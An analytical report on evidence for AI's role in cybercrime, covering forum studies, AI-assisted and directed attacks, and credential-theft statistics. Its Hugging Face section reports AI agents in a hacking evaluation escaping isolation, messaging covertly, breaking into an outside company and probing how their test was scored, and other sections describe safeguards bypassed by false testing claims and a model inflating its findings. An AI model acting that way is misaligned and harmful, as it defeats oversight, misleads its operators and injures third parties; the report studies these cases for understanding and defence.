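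The study also undermines the idea that criminal chatbots teach beginners to hack. Many people asked for free access to WormGPT and its imitators, but few described doing anything useful with them, and discussion of these products declined after early 2024. People claiming to be the developers of one widely reported chatbot admitted that it was little more than ChatGPT without restrictions. Beginners also valued belonging to a community of hackers as much as the knowledge they gained.

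Safety rules on mainstream models seemed to help. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but found them slower and less capable. The researchers conclude that safeguards can make large-scale abuse harder even when determined people get around them.

#### Limits of the study

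The study's main sample ends on 10 December 2025, so it covers only the first third of the month in which Flashpoint's count jumped. AI models have also improved a great deal since then. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find and combine software flaws about as well as highly skilled human researchers, so the study's failure to find such uses in 2025 is weak evidence about late 2026.

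Hughes and colleagues later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. The extra seven months averaged about 11,000 threads a month, up from about 2,600. If the archive covered the same forums throughout, matching threads became roughly four times as common, which would support Flashpoint's view that talk about AI has grown a lot. But the archive may have added forums, and search terms such as "model" catch many irrelevant threads. The researchers' firm conclusion that AI had not caused major disruption to cybercrime applies only up to the end of 2025.

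The forums are also open to anyone. The study does not cover invitation-only groups or private conversations, and it deliberately leaves out government hackers and serious organised crime. Some communities may have moved to Telegram, Discord and YouTube, according to the study. Flashpoint found most of its advertisements on Telegram, so its report and the study largely describe different places.

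The publicity for the study was also somewhat exaggerated, in the opposite direction from the coverage of Flashpoint. The University of Edinburgh's press release, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, describes an analysis of 100 million posts, but that is the size of the archive, not the sample. Its headline also leaves out the scammers and website owners who had made AI part of their business. The release does mention them further down, and its advice to industry is "don't panic yet".

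Sundriyal and colleagues provide some independent support for the finding that adoption is uneven. On Dread, 62% of the mentions of AI came from the hacking board. Over eight years, the board about exploiting banks had three mentions and the money laundering board had five. Their paper describes AI as saturating the communities where members share knowledge, which is a strong description given that only about 1% of the hacking board's content mentioned it. Posts about AI there got no more replies than other posts.

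### Doubt and distrust

Criminals disagree about AI for many of the same reasons as everyone else. Sophos found malware writers worrying that AI would take their work, and some established forum members did not believe Anthropic's claims about Mythos. In the CrimeBB threads, anxiety about jobs increased from mid-2025. Hughes and colleagues point out that layoffs in the software industry could push skilled programmers into crime, which might be AI's largest effect on crime.

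Forum members also resent AI-written posts. Some people build unearned reputations by using chatbots to write long explanations of basic subjects. When one forum's owner added AI features, a member called them "garbage" and asked for improvements to the site instead.

Customers have similar complaints. Open Measures' *Increased AI Usage in Dark Web Markets*, published on 4 December 2026, describes sellers automating their operations with AI and potential buyers on Dread having second thoughts as a result. The goods it mentions are mainly prescription drugs and unregulated peptides, so its findings may not apply to stolen data or malware. But distrust is a serious problem in any market where cheated customers can't go to the police.

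### Whether skilled criminals have gone quiet

All of this evidence comes from discussions that researchers can see. Flashpoint argued in its midyear report that criminals increasingly run AI on their own machines, and Sophos accepts that some may be experimenting quietly. If the most capable criminals have stopped posting, or never started, public discussion could make AI seem less useful to criminals than it is.

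Some evidence supports this. ReliaQuest, another security company, reports a shift from dedicated criminal chatbots to mainstream models and uncensored open-weight ones, and people who run a model at home have no seller to contact. The Cambridge study also found that discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined steadily. The researchers think this may be because the method worked, so people shared tips while they were learning and had less to discuss once they knew what to do.

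However, Hughes and colleagues have a good reply. If AI had made a big difference to hacking, they would expect somebody to be selling tools, guides or services on forums, as usually happens when a criminal technique works. Anyone who could demonstrate a reliable method would gain money and status. They did find this kind of evidence for scams and advertising schemes, where AI was useful, so its absence elsewhere is probably some evidence that AI has not made a big difference there.

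This reply works best for ordinary cybercriminals, who make money by selling to each other. It's much weaker for a closed ransomware group that writes its own malware and keeps the profits, because that group has every reason to hide a technique that gives it an advantage. Government hackers have even less reason to advertise. Open-weight models were also a poor substitute for commercial ones in 2025, which makes a general move to private systems less likely then, but this could change quickly as they improve.

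The claim about private systems is also hard to test by counting posts. If a rise in posts is taken to mean that criminals are adopting AI, and a fall to mean that they have adopted it and stopped posting about it, then no count could show that they haven't adopted it. Better evidence would have to come from seized computers, investigations of intrusions, and the records of AI companies whose models criminals have used.

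## From talk to attacks carried out by AI

Some of this evidence now exists. Google and Anthropic have described what hackers did with their models, and security researchers have found logs that attackers left on their own machines. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company without anyone telling them to. These cases are much more direct evidence of attacks than a count of posts, but "AI carried out the attack" can mean several very different things.

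### Three levels of AI involvement

In the earlier example, a criminal bought access to the network of a bookkeeper's employer. Suppose this criminal also has a good AI model.

In an assisted attack, AI helps a person with one step. For example, an attacker might use AI to write the ransom note and do everything else themselves.

The criminal might instead give an agent the stolen login and tell it to find the client files. The agent explores the network, looks for more passwords and copies files, while the criminal reads its summaries and decides what to steal and how much to demand. This is a directed attack, in which AI runs several steps but a person sets the goals.

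In an autonomous attack, AI runs the whole attack chain alone. For example, a criminal might give an AI agent a batch of stolen logins, tell it to make money from them, and take no further part. The agent would have to pick a victim, break in, take the files and collect the payment.

Real operations don't always fit a single category. A criminal may leave an agent scanning for victims overnight but write every phishing email by hand, and someone who approves all of an agent's plans without reading them isn't really directing it. The distinction still matters because Flashpoint's March press release was about autonomous attacks, while nearly all the evidence is about assisted and directed ones.

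### What an agent would have to do

An autonomous attack is difficult because the agent has to get through every stage without help.

| Stage | What the agent has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Gather information and judge who is worth attacking | It picks a victim with nothing valuable, or a system that belongs to someone else |
| Getting in | Use a stolen login, deceive an employee or exploit a software flaw | The login has expired, or the attack crashes the program without giving access |
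| Exploring the network | Make sense of unfamiliar computers and gain wider access | It misreads an unusual system, forgets earlier findings or sets off an alarm |
| Taking data | Recognise what is valuable and copy it out | It copies junk, or reports success when the copy failed |
| Getting paid | Negotiate, receive the money and hide its origin | The victim refuses, or the police trace the payment |

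Small failure rates compound. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each of the five stages would complete all five 59% of the time. But each stage involves many smaller actions. If an agent needs fifty of them and has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it would succeed only about 8% of the time. False reports of success are especially damaging because all the agent's later actions depend on them.

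Agents can notice some mistakes and try again, so the odds are often better than this. Even an 8% success rate may be acceptable to a criminal, who could send agents after a thousand companies and get into about eighty of them. The failures cost little if the computing power is cheap or stolen. An 8% chance would be much less attractive to a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry.

### Flashpoint's claims about deployment

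In March, Flashpoint described "operationalized" AI frameworks that could run attack chains "without direct human control". Most people would take this to mean that criminals were already using them in attacks.

Flashpoint vice president Ian Gray told Help Net Security that deployment was not yet widespread, and pointed to problems with reliability and integration. To automate an attack, criminals have to connect tools that were not designed to work together, and many were still using separate components. Gray compared the discussions to the early days of other criminal services, when experiments and tool building eventually led to large businesses.

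The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other. Flashpoint described the frameworks as "capable of" autonomous attacks, and a criminal can have such a tool without using it to attack autonomously.

By August, Flashpoint had dropped this caution and announced that operations had "fundamentally transitioned" from human-led campaigns to "machine-speed, AI-driven exploitation". In the accompanying press release, it argued that four figures together demonstrate the operational use of AI in attacks: 22 million illicit AI discussions, 1.7 billion stolen credentials, more than 21,600 new software flaws and a 45% rise in ransomware-as-a-service.

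None of the four figures counts attacks in which AI took part. Infostealers and ransomware were both thriving before agents could do much, so they could have grown for many other reasons. In the AI section of its midyear report, Flashpoint describes malicious models that write phishing messages, malware and code for exploiting flaws, but it doesn't describe any intrusions. Most of these uses would count as assisted attacks.

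Gray's own view seems to have changed too. Flashpoint's *Cybercrime at Machine Speed* (2026), a summary of a briefing he gave, quotes him calling criminals' move to private models "scarier" than their earlier public experiments. He may well be right that things had changed, since AI improved a lot between March and September. But Flashpoint describes this activity as "completely offline and shielded from public monitoring" without explaining how its analysts observed it.

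Other evidence gives some reason to doubt that private models had become the norm. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found a lot of interest in them on criminal forums, but also many complaints. Forum members estimated that a useful private model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and might take 3 to 12 months to train. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running models locally was "more of a burden than something productive". Open-weight models have improved since then, so this may no longer be true.

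### Help with single steps

The best evidence for the last quarter of 2025, when Flashpoint's count jumped, is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February. Google can see what people ask its model Gemini and also investigates intrusions, so it can sometimes connect a request to an attack. One group used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign.

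In most of Google's cases, government hackers used AI to assist their attacks. North Korean hackers who pose as recruiters used Gemini to research defence companies, job roles and salaries. An Iranian group gave it a target's biography and asked for a persona that might win the target's trust. A Chinese group used it several days a week for help with code, though Gemini refused some requests.

Google concluded that AI was making these groups more productive but had not given them "breakthrough capabilities". It noticed growing interest in agentic AI and found one tool whose sellers claimed it could create and maintain autonomous agents. However, Google had no evidence of anyone using such capabilities in real attacks. It also found HONESTCUE, a malicious program that uses Gemini to write part of its code while running. Google suspects that one person or a small group was still testing it.

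The main weakness of this evidence is that Google sees only what people do with Gemini and what its investigators find elsewhere. A hacker who used Gemini to translate emails and a rival model to run the intrusion would look to Google like a fairly modest user of AI.

#### VoidLink

AI can also do nearly all the work of a single step of an attack, most clearly in malware development. In January 2026, Check Point Research exposed VoidLink, a sophisticated set of Linux malware with more than 30 add-ons for use after a break-in. The researchers first thought a coordinated team had spent months building it.

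One developer built VoidLink with TRAE SOLO, a commercial programming tool from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The developer set the goals and limits, and an AI agent turned them into a detailed plan for three imaginary teams. The agent then wrote and tested the code in stages while the developer reviewed the results. VoidLink grew to more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week, and a first version was working by about 4 December 2025.

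Check Point says this would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks. That estimate may come from the AI's own plan, which would make it a not very reliable measure of the time saved. But the saving would be large even if the true figure were ten weeks, and forum members were describing nothing like it at the time.

The developer clearly knew a lot about security, so VoidLink doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same. It also isn't evidence of an autonomous attack, because a person directed the work and Check Point's account covers how the malware was developed, not how it was used.

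Check Point learned that AI had written the malware only because the developer carelessly exposed the planning documents. The malware itself contained no sign of it. There may be many similar programs whose developers were more careful, and Check Point now advises analysts to assume that AI was involved even when they see no evidence.

#### What the attackers' logs show

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, published a study of logs that AI tools had left on attackers' machines. Programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which let an AI model write software and run commands, keep a log of the user's requests. Axios had early access to the study, and its article *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that the attackers had exposed the logs by accident.

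These logs are unusually good evidence because someone typing instructions into a coding tool is mostly trying to get it to work, and has less reason to boast than someone posting on a forum. The logs also include failures, which sellers rarely advertise.

Skill mattered a great deal. One person with little knowledge of programming got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send it. The model's objections began once the real purpose became obvious, after it had written the basic tool. The person still struggled to improve or repair the tool, because every change meant dealing with more objections.

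Another person knew a lot about bulk email but much less about programming. They had AI build a system to find out which of tens of millions of addresses still worked, often giving it instructions as short as "u do it". The system sent mail, but its messages failed an authentication check throughout the period the logs cover, its statistics were often impossible, and its control pages kept failing. The AI spent a substantial part of the sessions fixing problems it had caused with earlier changes.

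Talos found that safeguards did little in most cases. Many people claimed that they owned a system or had permission to test it, and the model went ahead. This finding is more pessimistic than the CrimeBB forum study, where members complained that tricks for getting around safety rules rarely lasted. The two may differ because a request to test a network looks just like ordinary security work, so the user doesn't need a trick.

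### Attacks under human direction

The best-known case of a directed attack became public in November 2025, shortly before the surge Flashpoint recorded in December. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They persuaded Anthropic's model Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently.

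There are good reasons to be careful with this account. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that others could have used to look for the same campaign in their own records. Anthropic was therefore almost the only source. It also sells AI to companies that have to defend themselves, so it benefits if they conclude that they need AI for defense.

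The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. If Claude made thousands of attempts to find a way in while a person spent ten minutes deciding whom to attack, Claude did almost all the work, but the person made the most important decision. Anthropic reported that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It also said Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have logins that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

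These objections make the campaign less impressive, but it still went beyond an ordinary AI-assisted attack. An agent that carries out most of the technical work in an intrusion is a real change, even if it needs supervision and usually fails.

#### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) suggests that this way of working spread quickly. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack itself. The people behind these attacks ranged from government spies to a lone activist.

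Some of the criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

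A French-speaking activist, working alone, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data. They also built a search engine where people linked to a political movement could be looked up by name. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, so the activist paid nothing for the AI.

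Russian-speaking spies used AI to monitor whether security products had detected their malware. If so, AI agents altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. This could be a serious problem for defenders, who have usually slowed attackers down by learning to recognise their tools. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones.

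Anthropic describes several of these operations as autonomous because agents worked for hours or days with little supervision. But by the definitions used here, they were mostly directed attacks, since Anthropic notes that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. The Russian group's operation was mixed, because a person chose each target while scheduled programs renewed stolen access and copied victims' files with no one involved.

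More autonomy did not necessarily mean more harm. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in the report. The techniques were familiar ones, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software flaws. According to Anthropic, the main change is that attacks take less work per victim, because one person can now handle dozens of victims at once.

This report is easier to check than the one from November 2025. For several cases, Anthropic published technical traces such as server addresses, and Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian group's methods in July. Anthropic's statements about how much of the work AI did are still hard to verify, since only Anthropic can see the full record of what people asked Claude to do.

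The cases also aren't representative of criminals in general. Anthropic warns that they "aren't typical misuse", but the most notable and novel activity it has found. It can't see how people use other companies' models or models on their own machines, and it can't report operations it failed to detect. It says the hacking cases didn't involve its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so the attacks relied on weaker systems than the best available.

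#### Less successful attempts

The Cisco Talos logs provide useful balance because they include many directed attacks that went badly. A Brazilian Portuguese speaker let a model run more than 500 commands over 64 sessions. At one point the model tried around 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked. Some of this person's work may have been legitimate security testing, a common ambiguity in such logs.

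A Chinese speaker got further with an AI assistant, which took more than 4,200 actions over two very long sessions, mostly after the user had given it a goal and perhaps a hint. The assistant found a way to watch recordings from live camera services without an account, then built a program to play them. But when the user asked for full control of a server, the assistant caused only what looked like crashes.

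A French speaker used AI to help build a system that searched for vulnerable websites and stole passwords and keys from them. The system started from a list of 90 million web addresses and later worked from a shorter list of 9,180 possible victims. The files Talos recovered appear to contain data from 54 of them. That is about 0.6% of the shorter list, but a low success rate is not much of an obstacle for a criminal who doesn't care which companies get hit. The stolen keys may also have given access to other victims.

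### Attacks that ran without supervision

The closest thing to an autonomous attack in the Cisco Talos study is a toolkit called Hephaestus. It divides an intrusion among more than a dozen specialised agents, which follow 15 written plans. Once started, it can research a victim, break in and secure lasting access without human involvement. Talos found that the toolkit's operators had run several campaigns over months and carried out a series of successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia.

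This is strong evidence that unattended break-ins have happened outside laboratories, but not quite evidence of a full autonomous attack, because the unattended part ended once the toolkit had secure access. It is also unclear how many of the operators were criminals. Talos classes Hephaestus as a toolkit for red teams, who attack organisations, with their permission, to test their defences. It says it often couldn't tell whether people doing this kind of work had a client.

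In another case, with a much clearer criminal purpose, a Spanish speaker set up a permanent agent with the persona of a malicious hacker and pointed it at small cryptocurrency applications inside Telegram. When a mainstream model objected, this person switched to an uncensored one. After guiding the agent for a period, they let it go through a list of targets alone. For at least one target, it copied a database with more than 1,300 users and prepared a withdrawal of funds. A person had still chosen the kind of victim and worked out the method beforehand.

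The logs also describe a plan by a Turkish speaker who ran a network of hijacked computers for mining cryptocurrency. This person wanted several AI workers to divide up the work and take orders through Telegram. Talos found no evidence that the system ever ran. If the same person had discussed the idea in a public channel, that could easily have counted as an illicit AI discussion about autonomous attacks.

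### The Hugging Face break-in

The most capable AI attackers on record were not operated by criminals. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models and datasets, reported an intrusion into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but Hugging Face did not know whose AI system it was.

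Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test, and the agents were supposed to work separately without internet access. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code as proof. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may be impossible.

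The agents mostly didn't give up. Some found a way to leave messages for each other in a system OpenAI used to distribute software, and others got onto the internet. By 10 July, they had collected working Hugging Face passwords or keys that people had left exposed online. On 11 July, they used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a day later they had administrator-level access to several groups of its computers. During this time, they divided up the work, asked each other for help and sometimes got in each other's way.

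METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring system would also check how they had got the code. OpenAI's version didn't include that check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

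In some of their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. They obtained a limited amount of private data, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

The evidence here is better than in any of the criminal cases, because the victim, the operator and an outside investigator all published accounts. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events before it knew who was responsible. METR's investigation was more limited, because its researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to let OpenAI remove confidential material. But METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

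#### What criminals would still need

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Cisco Talos wrote that the capabilities exist and "the only missing ingredient is malicious intent", which is a little too simple, because OpenAI had advantages that a typical criminal lacks. The main model in the attack was an internal one that OpenAI had not released, and OpenAI had turned down its safeguards and launched tens of thousands of agents at its own expense.

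The agents also never had to make money. They didn't negotiate with Hugging Face, or receive or hide a payment, which are the stages where Anthropic found people most involved. Being conspicuous also didn't matter to them. An extortion gang that left 17,000 events in its victim's records might be locked out before it could finish.

But these obstacles probably won't last. OpenAI expects other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon, and criminals already steal API keys to run agents at someone else's expense. They also don't need agents that can do everything. A gang could use AI for the break-in and handle the negotiations itself, and its victims would notice little difference from a fully automated attack.

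The incident shows that Flashpoint was right to take autonomous attacks seriously, and that Gray's doubts about reliability were becoming outdated within months, at least for the best models. But it is also awkward for Flashpoint's argument, because nobody planned the attack on a forum or advertised it on Telegram, so Flashpoint's count of posts could not have warned of it.

### How common these attacks are

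None of these sources measures what share of attacks involve AI, or how many attacks AI has run. They all start from known uses of AI and describe what people did, so we can learn from them what is possible but little about how common it is.

The sources don't give a count of cases that could be tracked over time. Talos writes that attackers' use of AI "is exploding", but it describes its collection of logs only as "significant" and doesn't compare it with an earlier one. Anthropic says that the methods of the November 2025 campaign have spread to every class of attacker it investigated. But it investigated these attackers because they had used Claude, so its finding can't show how many others have adopted the same methods.

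These cases may overstate or understate AI's importance. Anthropic chose its most remarkable cases, which exaggerate what the average criminal can do. Talos studied people careless enough to leave their logs exposed, who are probably less skilled than average. Check Point Research notes that the most capable people leave far fewer traces on open forums, and it would have misjudged VoidLink without a lucky find.

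To measure how often AI carries out attacks, researchers would have to start with attacks rather than with AI. A company that investigates break-ins could review every case it handled in a year and record whether each stage showed evidence of an AI agent. Thousands of actions within a few hours would be one sign, though ordinary automated tools can also work quickly. The result would be a minimum, since AI that only wrote the malware or the phishing email might leave no trace. But even a rough minimum from a few hundred ordinary break-ins would be better evidence than another 22 million posts.

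## The 3.3 billion stolen credentials

Flashpoint's count of stolen credentials is more concrete than its count of posts. An infostealer log normally comes from a computer that somebody infected, so the 3.3 billion figure is evidence of crimes that have already happened. But it is almost as hard to interpret as the 1,500%. Flashpoint is vague about what one credential is, and it appears from its own figures to have changed its counting method between 2024 and 2025.

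### From infection to sale

Yadav (2025), in *Infostealers Fuel 2.1B Credentials and 23M Host Infections*, reports that renting an infostealer costs about $200 a month on underground markets. The customer then has to get people to run the program. The teenager's game cheat in the earlier example is one way to do this. Another is ClickFix, in which a web page tells visitors to run a command on their computer, supposedly to fix a fault or prove they are human, and the command installs malware. Dozens of groups used ClickFix in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly report by Google's team for investigating break-ins.

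Once running, the infostealer searches the browser's files. A browser encrypts saved passwords, but it has to decrypt them to fill in login forms, and malware running under the same user's account can often decrypt them too. The infostealer also takes session cookies, saved payment cards and the personal details the browser enters into forms. Flashpoint notes that logs can also include the computer's operating system, installed business programs and network address. These details help a buyer work out whether the computer belongs to a company.

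All this may take only minutes, and antivirus software doesn't always stop it. SpyCloud recovers stolen logins from criminal sources and sells warnings about them. In *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, it reports that 40% of the infections it recorded in 2025 were on machines with antivirus or similar protection. The sample leaves out the infections that such software blocked, so 40% isn't the share it misses.

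The thief then sells the log. Most logs are cheap, partly because nobody has checked whether the logins in them still work. A broker who has found a way into a company can charge much more. SpyCloud puts typical prices at around $700 for access through an ordinary account and $1,300 through an administrator account.

A single stolen password can cause serious damage. Security Management's *1.8 Billion Credentials Stolen in the First Half of 2025* describes what happened to Orange Spain, a telecoms company. In 2023, an infostealer copied an employee's login for the company's account at RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe. The password was "ripeadmin", and the account didn't require a second factor, such as a code from a phone. An intruder later used the login to change settings that other networks use to reach Orange, causing an internet outage of about three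 hours.

### How a stolen cookie gets past a second factor

If the account had required a code, the password alone would not have been enough. A stolen session cookie can get around that requirement because the website already checked the code when the user logged in.

When the bookkeeper from the earlier example logs in to a website, the site checks the password and the code, then gives the browser a cookie containing a long random string. The browser sends this string back with every request, and the website accepts it as proof that the bookkeeper has passed both checks. Without it, the bookkeeper would have to log in again for every page. If a thief loads a copy of the cookie into another browser, the website may not be able to tell the thief from the bookkeeper.

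Some websites try to spot this by looking for a sudden change of country or browser. Flashpoint reports that attackers respond by using the technical details in the log to imitate the victim's computer.

A stolen cookie stops working when the session expires or the website cancels it, which may take minutes at a bank and months on a social network. Logging out often helps, but some websites only delete the cookie from the user's browser, so the thief's copy stays valid. Changing the password may not help, SpyCloud warns, because a new password doesn't necessarily end open sessions. A company that finds an employee's details in a log should therefore cancel every open session as well as change the passwords. It has to clean the infected computer first, or the infostealer may copy the new passwords.

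The tokens that connect one online service to another can be even more useful to a thief. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* describes attackers collecting session cookies and long-lived tokens of this kind. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from the sales tool Salesloft Drift to reach companies' data in Salesforce, a service for managing customer records.

### What one credential is

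In its March press release, Flashpoint describes the 3.3 billion as "compromised credentials and cloud tokens". Help Net Security includes session cookies and personal records in the same total. Flashpoint calls the 1.7 billion stolen in the first half of 2026 "stolen credentials" in its midyear report, "credentials and identity data points" in the accompanying blog post, and "credentials and identity artifacts" in the press release. Identity data points might include information that can't be used to log in to an account, such as a home address that a browser fills into forms.

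If the bookkeeper's browser contains 50 saved logins, 200 cookies and 20 pieces of personal information, the same infection could count as 50 stolen credentials or 270, depending on the definition. Most of the cookies would be worthless to a thief, because only some cookies keep people logged in, while others remember language settings or track visitors for advertising.

Flashpoint's total probably includes a lot besides usernames and passwords, though not every stolen cookie. It works out at 297 credentials per infected machine, about six times SpyCloud's figure. In a press release carried by TechRound, SpyCloud reported 642.4 million credentials from 13.2 million infections, or about 49 per infection. SpyCloud counts stolen cookies separately and found 8.6 billion of them in 2025, more than Flashpoint's entire 3.3 billion.

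If the 11.1 million machines in Flashpoint's data had held as many logins on average as those in SpyCloud's, they would have produced about 540 million, or a sixth of the 3.3 billion reported. This estimate is rough because the two companies collect from different places and may treat duplicates differently, but it is probably closer to what most people imagine when they read about stolen credentials.

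### Duplicates, age and validity

Criminals constantly copy and resell logs. One seller might offer the bookkeeper's log alone, another might bundle it with a million others, and a third might post the bundle on Telegram to attract subscribers. Anyone who collects all three has three copies of each of the bookkeeper's passwords. In its blog post on the midyear report, Flashpoint calls the infected machines "unique", but it doesn't say the same about the credentials.

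Removing duplicates can greatly reduce a count of stolen credentials. Troy Hunt, the founder of Have I Been Pwned, a free service that tells people whether their email address appears in stolen data, processed a collection of infostealer logs called ALIEN TXTBASE. Its 23 billion rows contained 493 million unique pairs of website and email address, about 2% of the number of rows, and 284 million unique email addresses.

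Much of the data in a new collection may also be old. In *That 16 Billion Password Story*, Hunt examined logs connected with widely reported claims of 16 billion stolen passwords. He found 231 million different passwords and 109 million email addresses, and his service already had 96% of each. He couldn't tell when the infections had happened, but expected a lot of the data to be old or repackaged. *Weekly Update 475* reports that another set of logs, from the threat intelligence platform Synthient, contained 183 million addresses, about 9% of which were new to the service.

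Other collections do contain a lot of new material. Hunt's *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed*, from November 2025, reported 1.3 billion different passwords, 625 million of which he had never seen before. But these came from credential stuffing lists, which criminals compile from many sources and try on other websites in the hope that people have reused their passwords. A large number of unfamiliar passwords therefore doesn't necessarily mean that computers have been newly infected.

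Flashpoint's total can't contain as many duplicates as ALIEN TXTBASE did. If only 2% of the 3.3 billion were unique, each infected machine would have yielded about six credentials, far fewer than a typical browser stores. Flashpoint presumably removes at least some duplicates, but it doesn't say how many remain.

A stolen password can work for years if nobody changes it, while many session cookies expire within days or weeks. Before adding the Synthient logs to Have I Been Pwned, Hunt asked some of the people in them about their records, and *Inside the Synthient Threat Data* reports that the data repeatedly proved genuine. Paubox's *Have I Been Pwned adds 2 billion email addresses database* reports that many of the passwords in the credential stuffing lists were still in use. Flashpoint counts passwords and cookies together without saying what share still worked when it found them, so its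 total is a poor measure of how many accounts criminals could open.

### Flashpoint's figures since 2024

The 3.3 billion credentials stolen by infostealers in 2025 are 57% more than the 2.1 billion that Flashpoint (2025) reported for 2024. The same report gave a 2024 total of 3.2 billion from all sources, including data breaches. Comparing the 2025 infostealer figure with that total gives a rise of only 3%, but the comparison is not like-for-like.

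| Period | Credentials from infostealers | Infected machines | Credentials per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.1 billion | 23 million | 91 |
| First half of 2025 | 1.8 billion | 5.8 million | 310 |
| All of 2025 | 3.3 billion | 11.1 million | 297 |
| First half of 2026 | 1.7 billion | 7.4 million | 230 |

The number of infected machines fell by 52% between 2024 and 2025, which Flashpoint left out of its March press release. Much of this fall may be due to the decline of one infostealer, Redline. Yadav reports that it infected nearly 9.9 million machines in 2024, 43% of the total. In 2025 it wasn't among the five most active infostealers, which were Lumma, Acreed, Rhadamanthys, Vidar and StealC.

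The average machine yielded more than three times as many credentials, which is harder to explain because people don't suddenly triple the number of passwords they save. Newer infostealers may copy more, and Flashpoint may have got better at finding complete logs. The simplest explanation is that Flashpoint began counting more kinds of data, such as cookies and form details. Campus Technology's *Report Identifies Surge in Credential Theft and Breaches* (2025) lists both as part of the total for early 2025.

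The timing fits a change in counting. In March 2025, Flashpoint said that criminals had stolen over 200 million credentials so far that year, a figure Yadav says covers the first two months. By the end of June, the total was 1.8 billion. The average had apparently risen from 100 million a month in January and February to 400 million a month from March to June. A delay in collecting logs could also produce this pattern, because thieves don't sell everything immediately. In either case, much of the 57% increase may not reflect more theft.

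The later figures are probably more comparable with each other. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, infected machines rose by about 27%, but stolen credentials fell by 6%. Flashpoint calls the 27% rise "period-over-period" in its midyear report, and Muncaster (2026), in *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months*, takes this to mean an increase on the previous six months. But Flashpoint must have been comparing with a year earlier, because subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year leaves about 5.3 million machines for the second half, and a rise from there to 7.4 million in the first half of 2026 would be 40%.

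#### Two doubtful percentages

Flashpoint wrongly said in its 2024 figures that the 2.1 billion credentials from infostealers were 75% of the 3.2 billion total. The correct share is 66%. Yadav repeated the 75% figure.

In July 2025, Flashpoint's *Navigating 2025’s Midyear Threats* (2025) gave a more misleading number, saying that credential theft by infostealers had "skyrocketed by 800%" since the beginning of the year. Journalists had to guess what the increase was measured against. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staggering 800% Rise in Infostealer Credential Theft* (2025) took this to be the previous six months, while Campus Technology took it to be the same period of 2024.

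Neither reading is plausible. An 800% rise to 1.8 billion means the earlier figure was 200 million. If infostealers had stolen only 200 million credentials in one half of 2024, they would have had to steal 1.9 billion in the other half to reach that year's total.

However, Flashpoint had given the 200 million figure for the first two months of 2025, so it seems to have compared the total for January and February with the total for January to June. Even if criminals had stolen the same amount every month, that comparison would have shown a 200% increase. A fairer comparison would be with half of the 2024 total, which gives a rise of about 71%, and part of that may reflect the change in counting.

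### The takedowns of Lumma and Rhadamanthys

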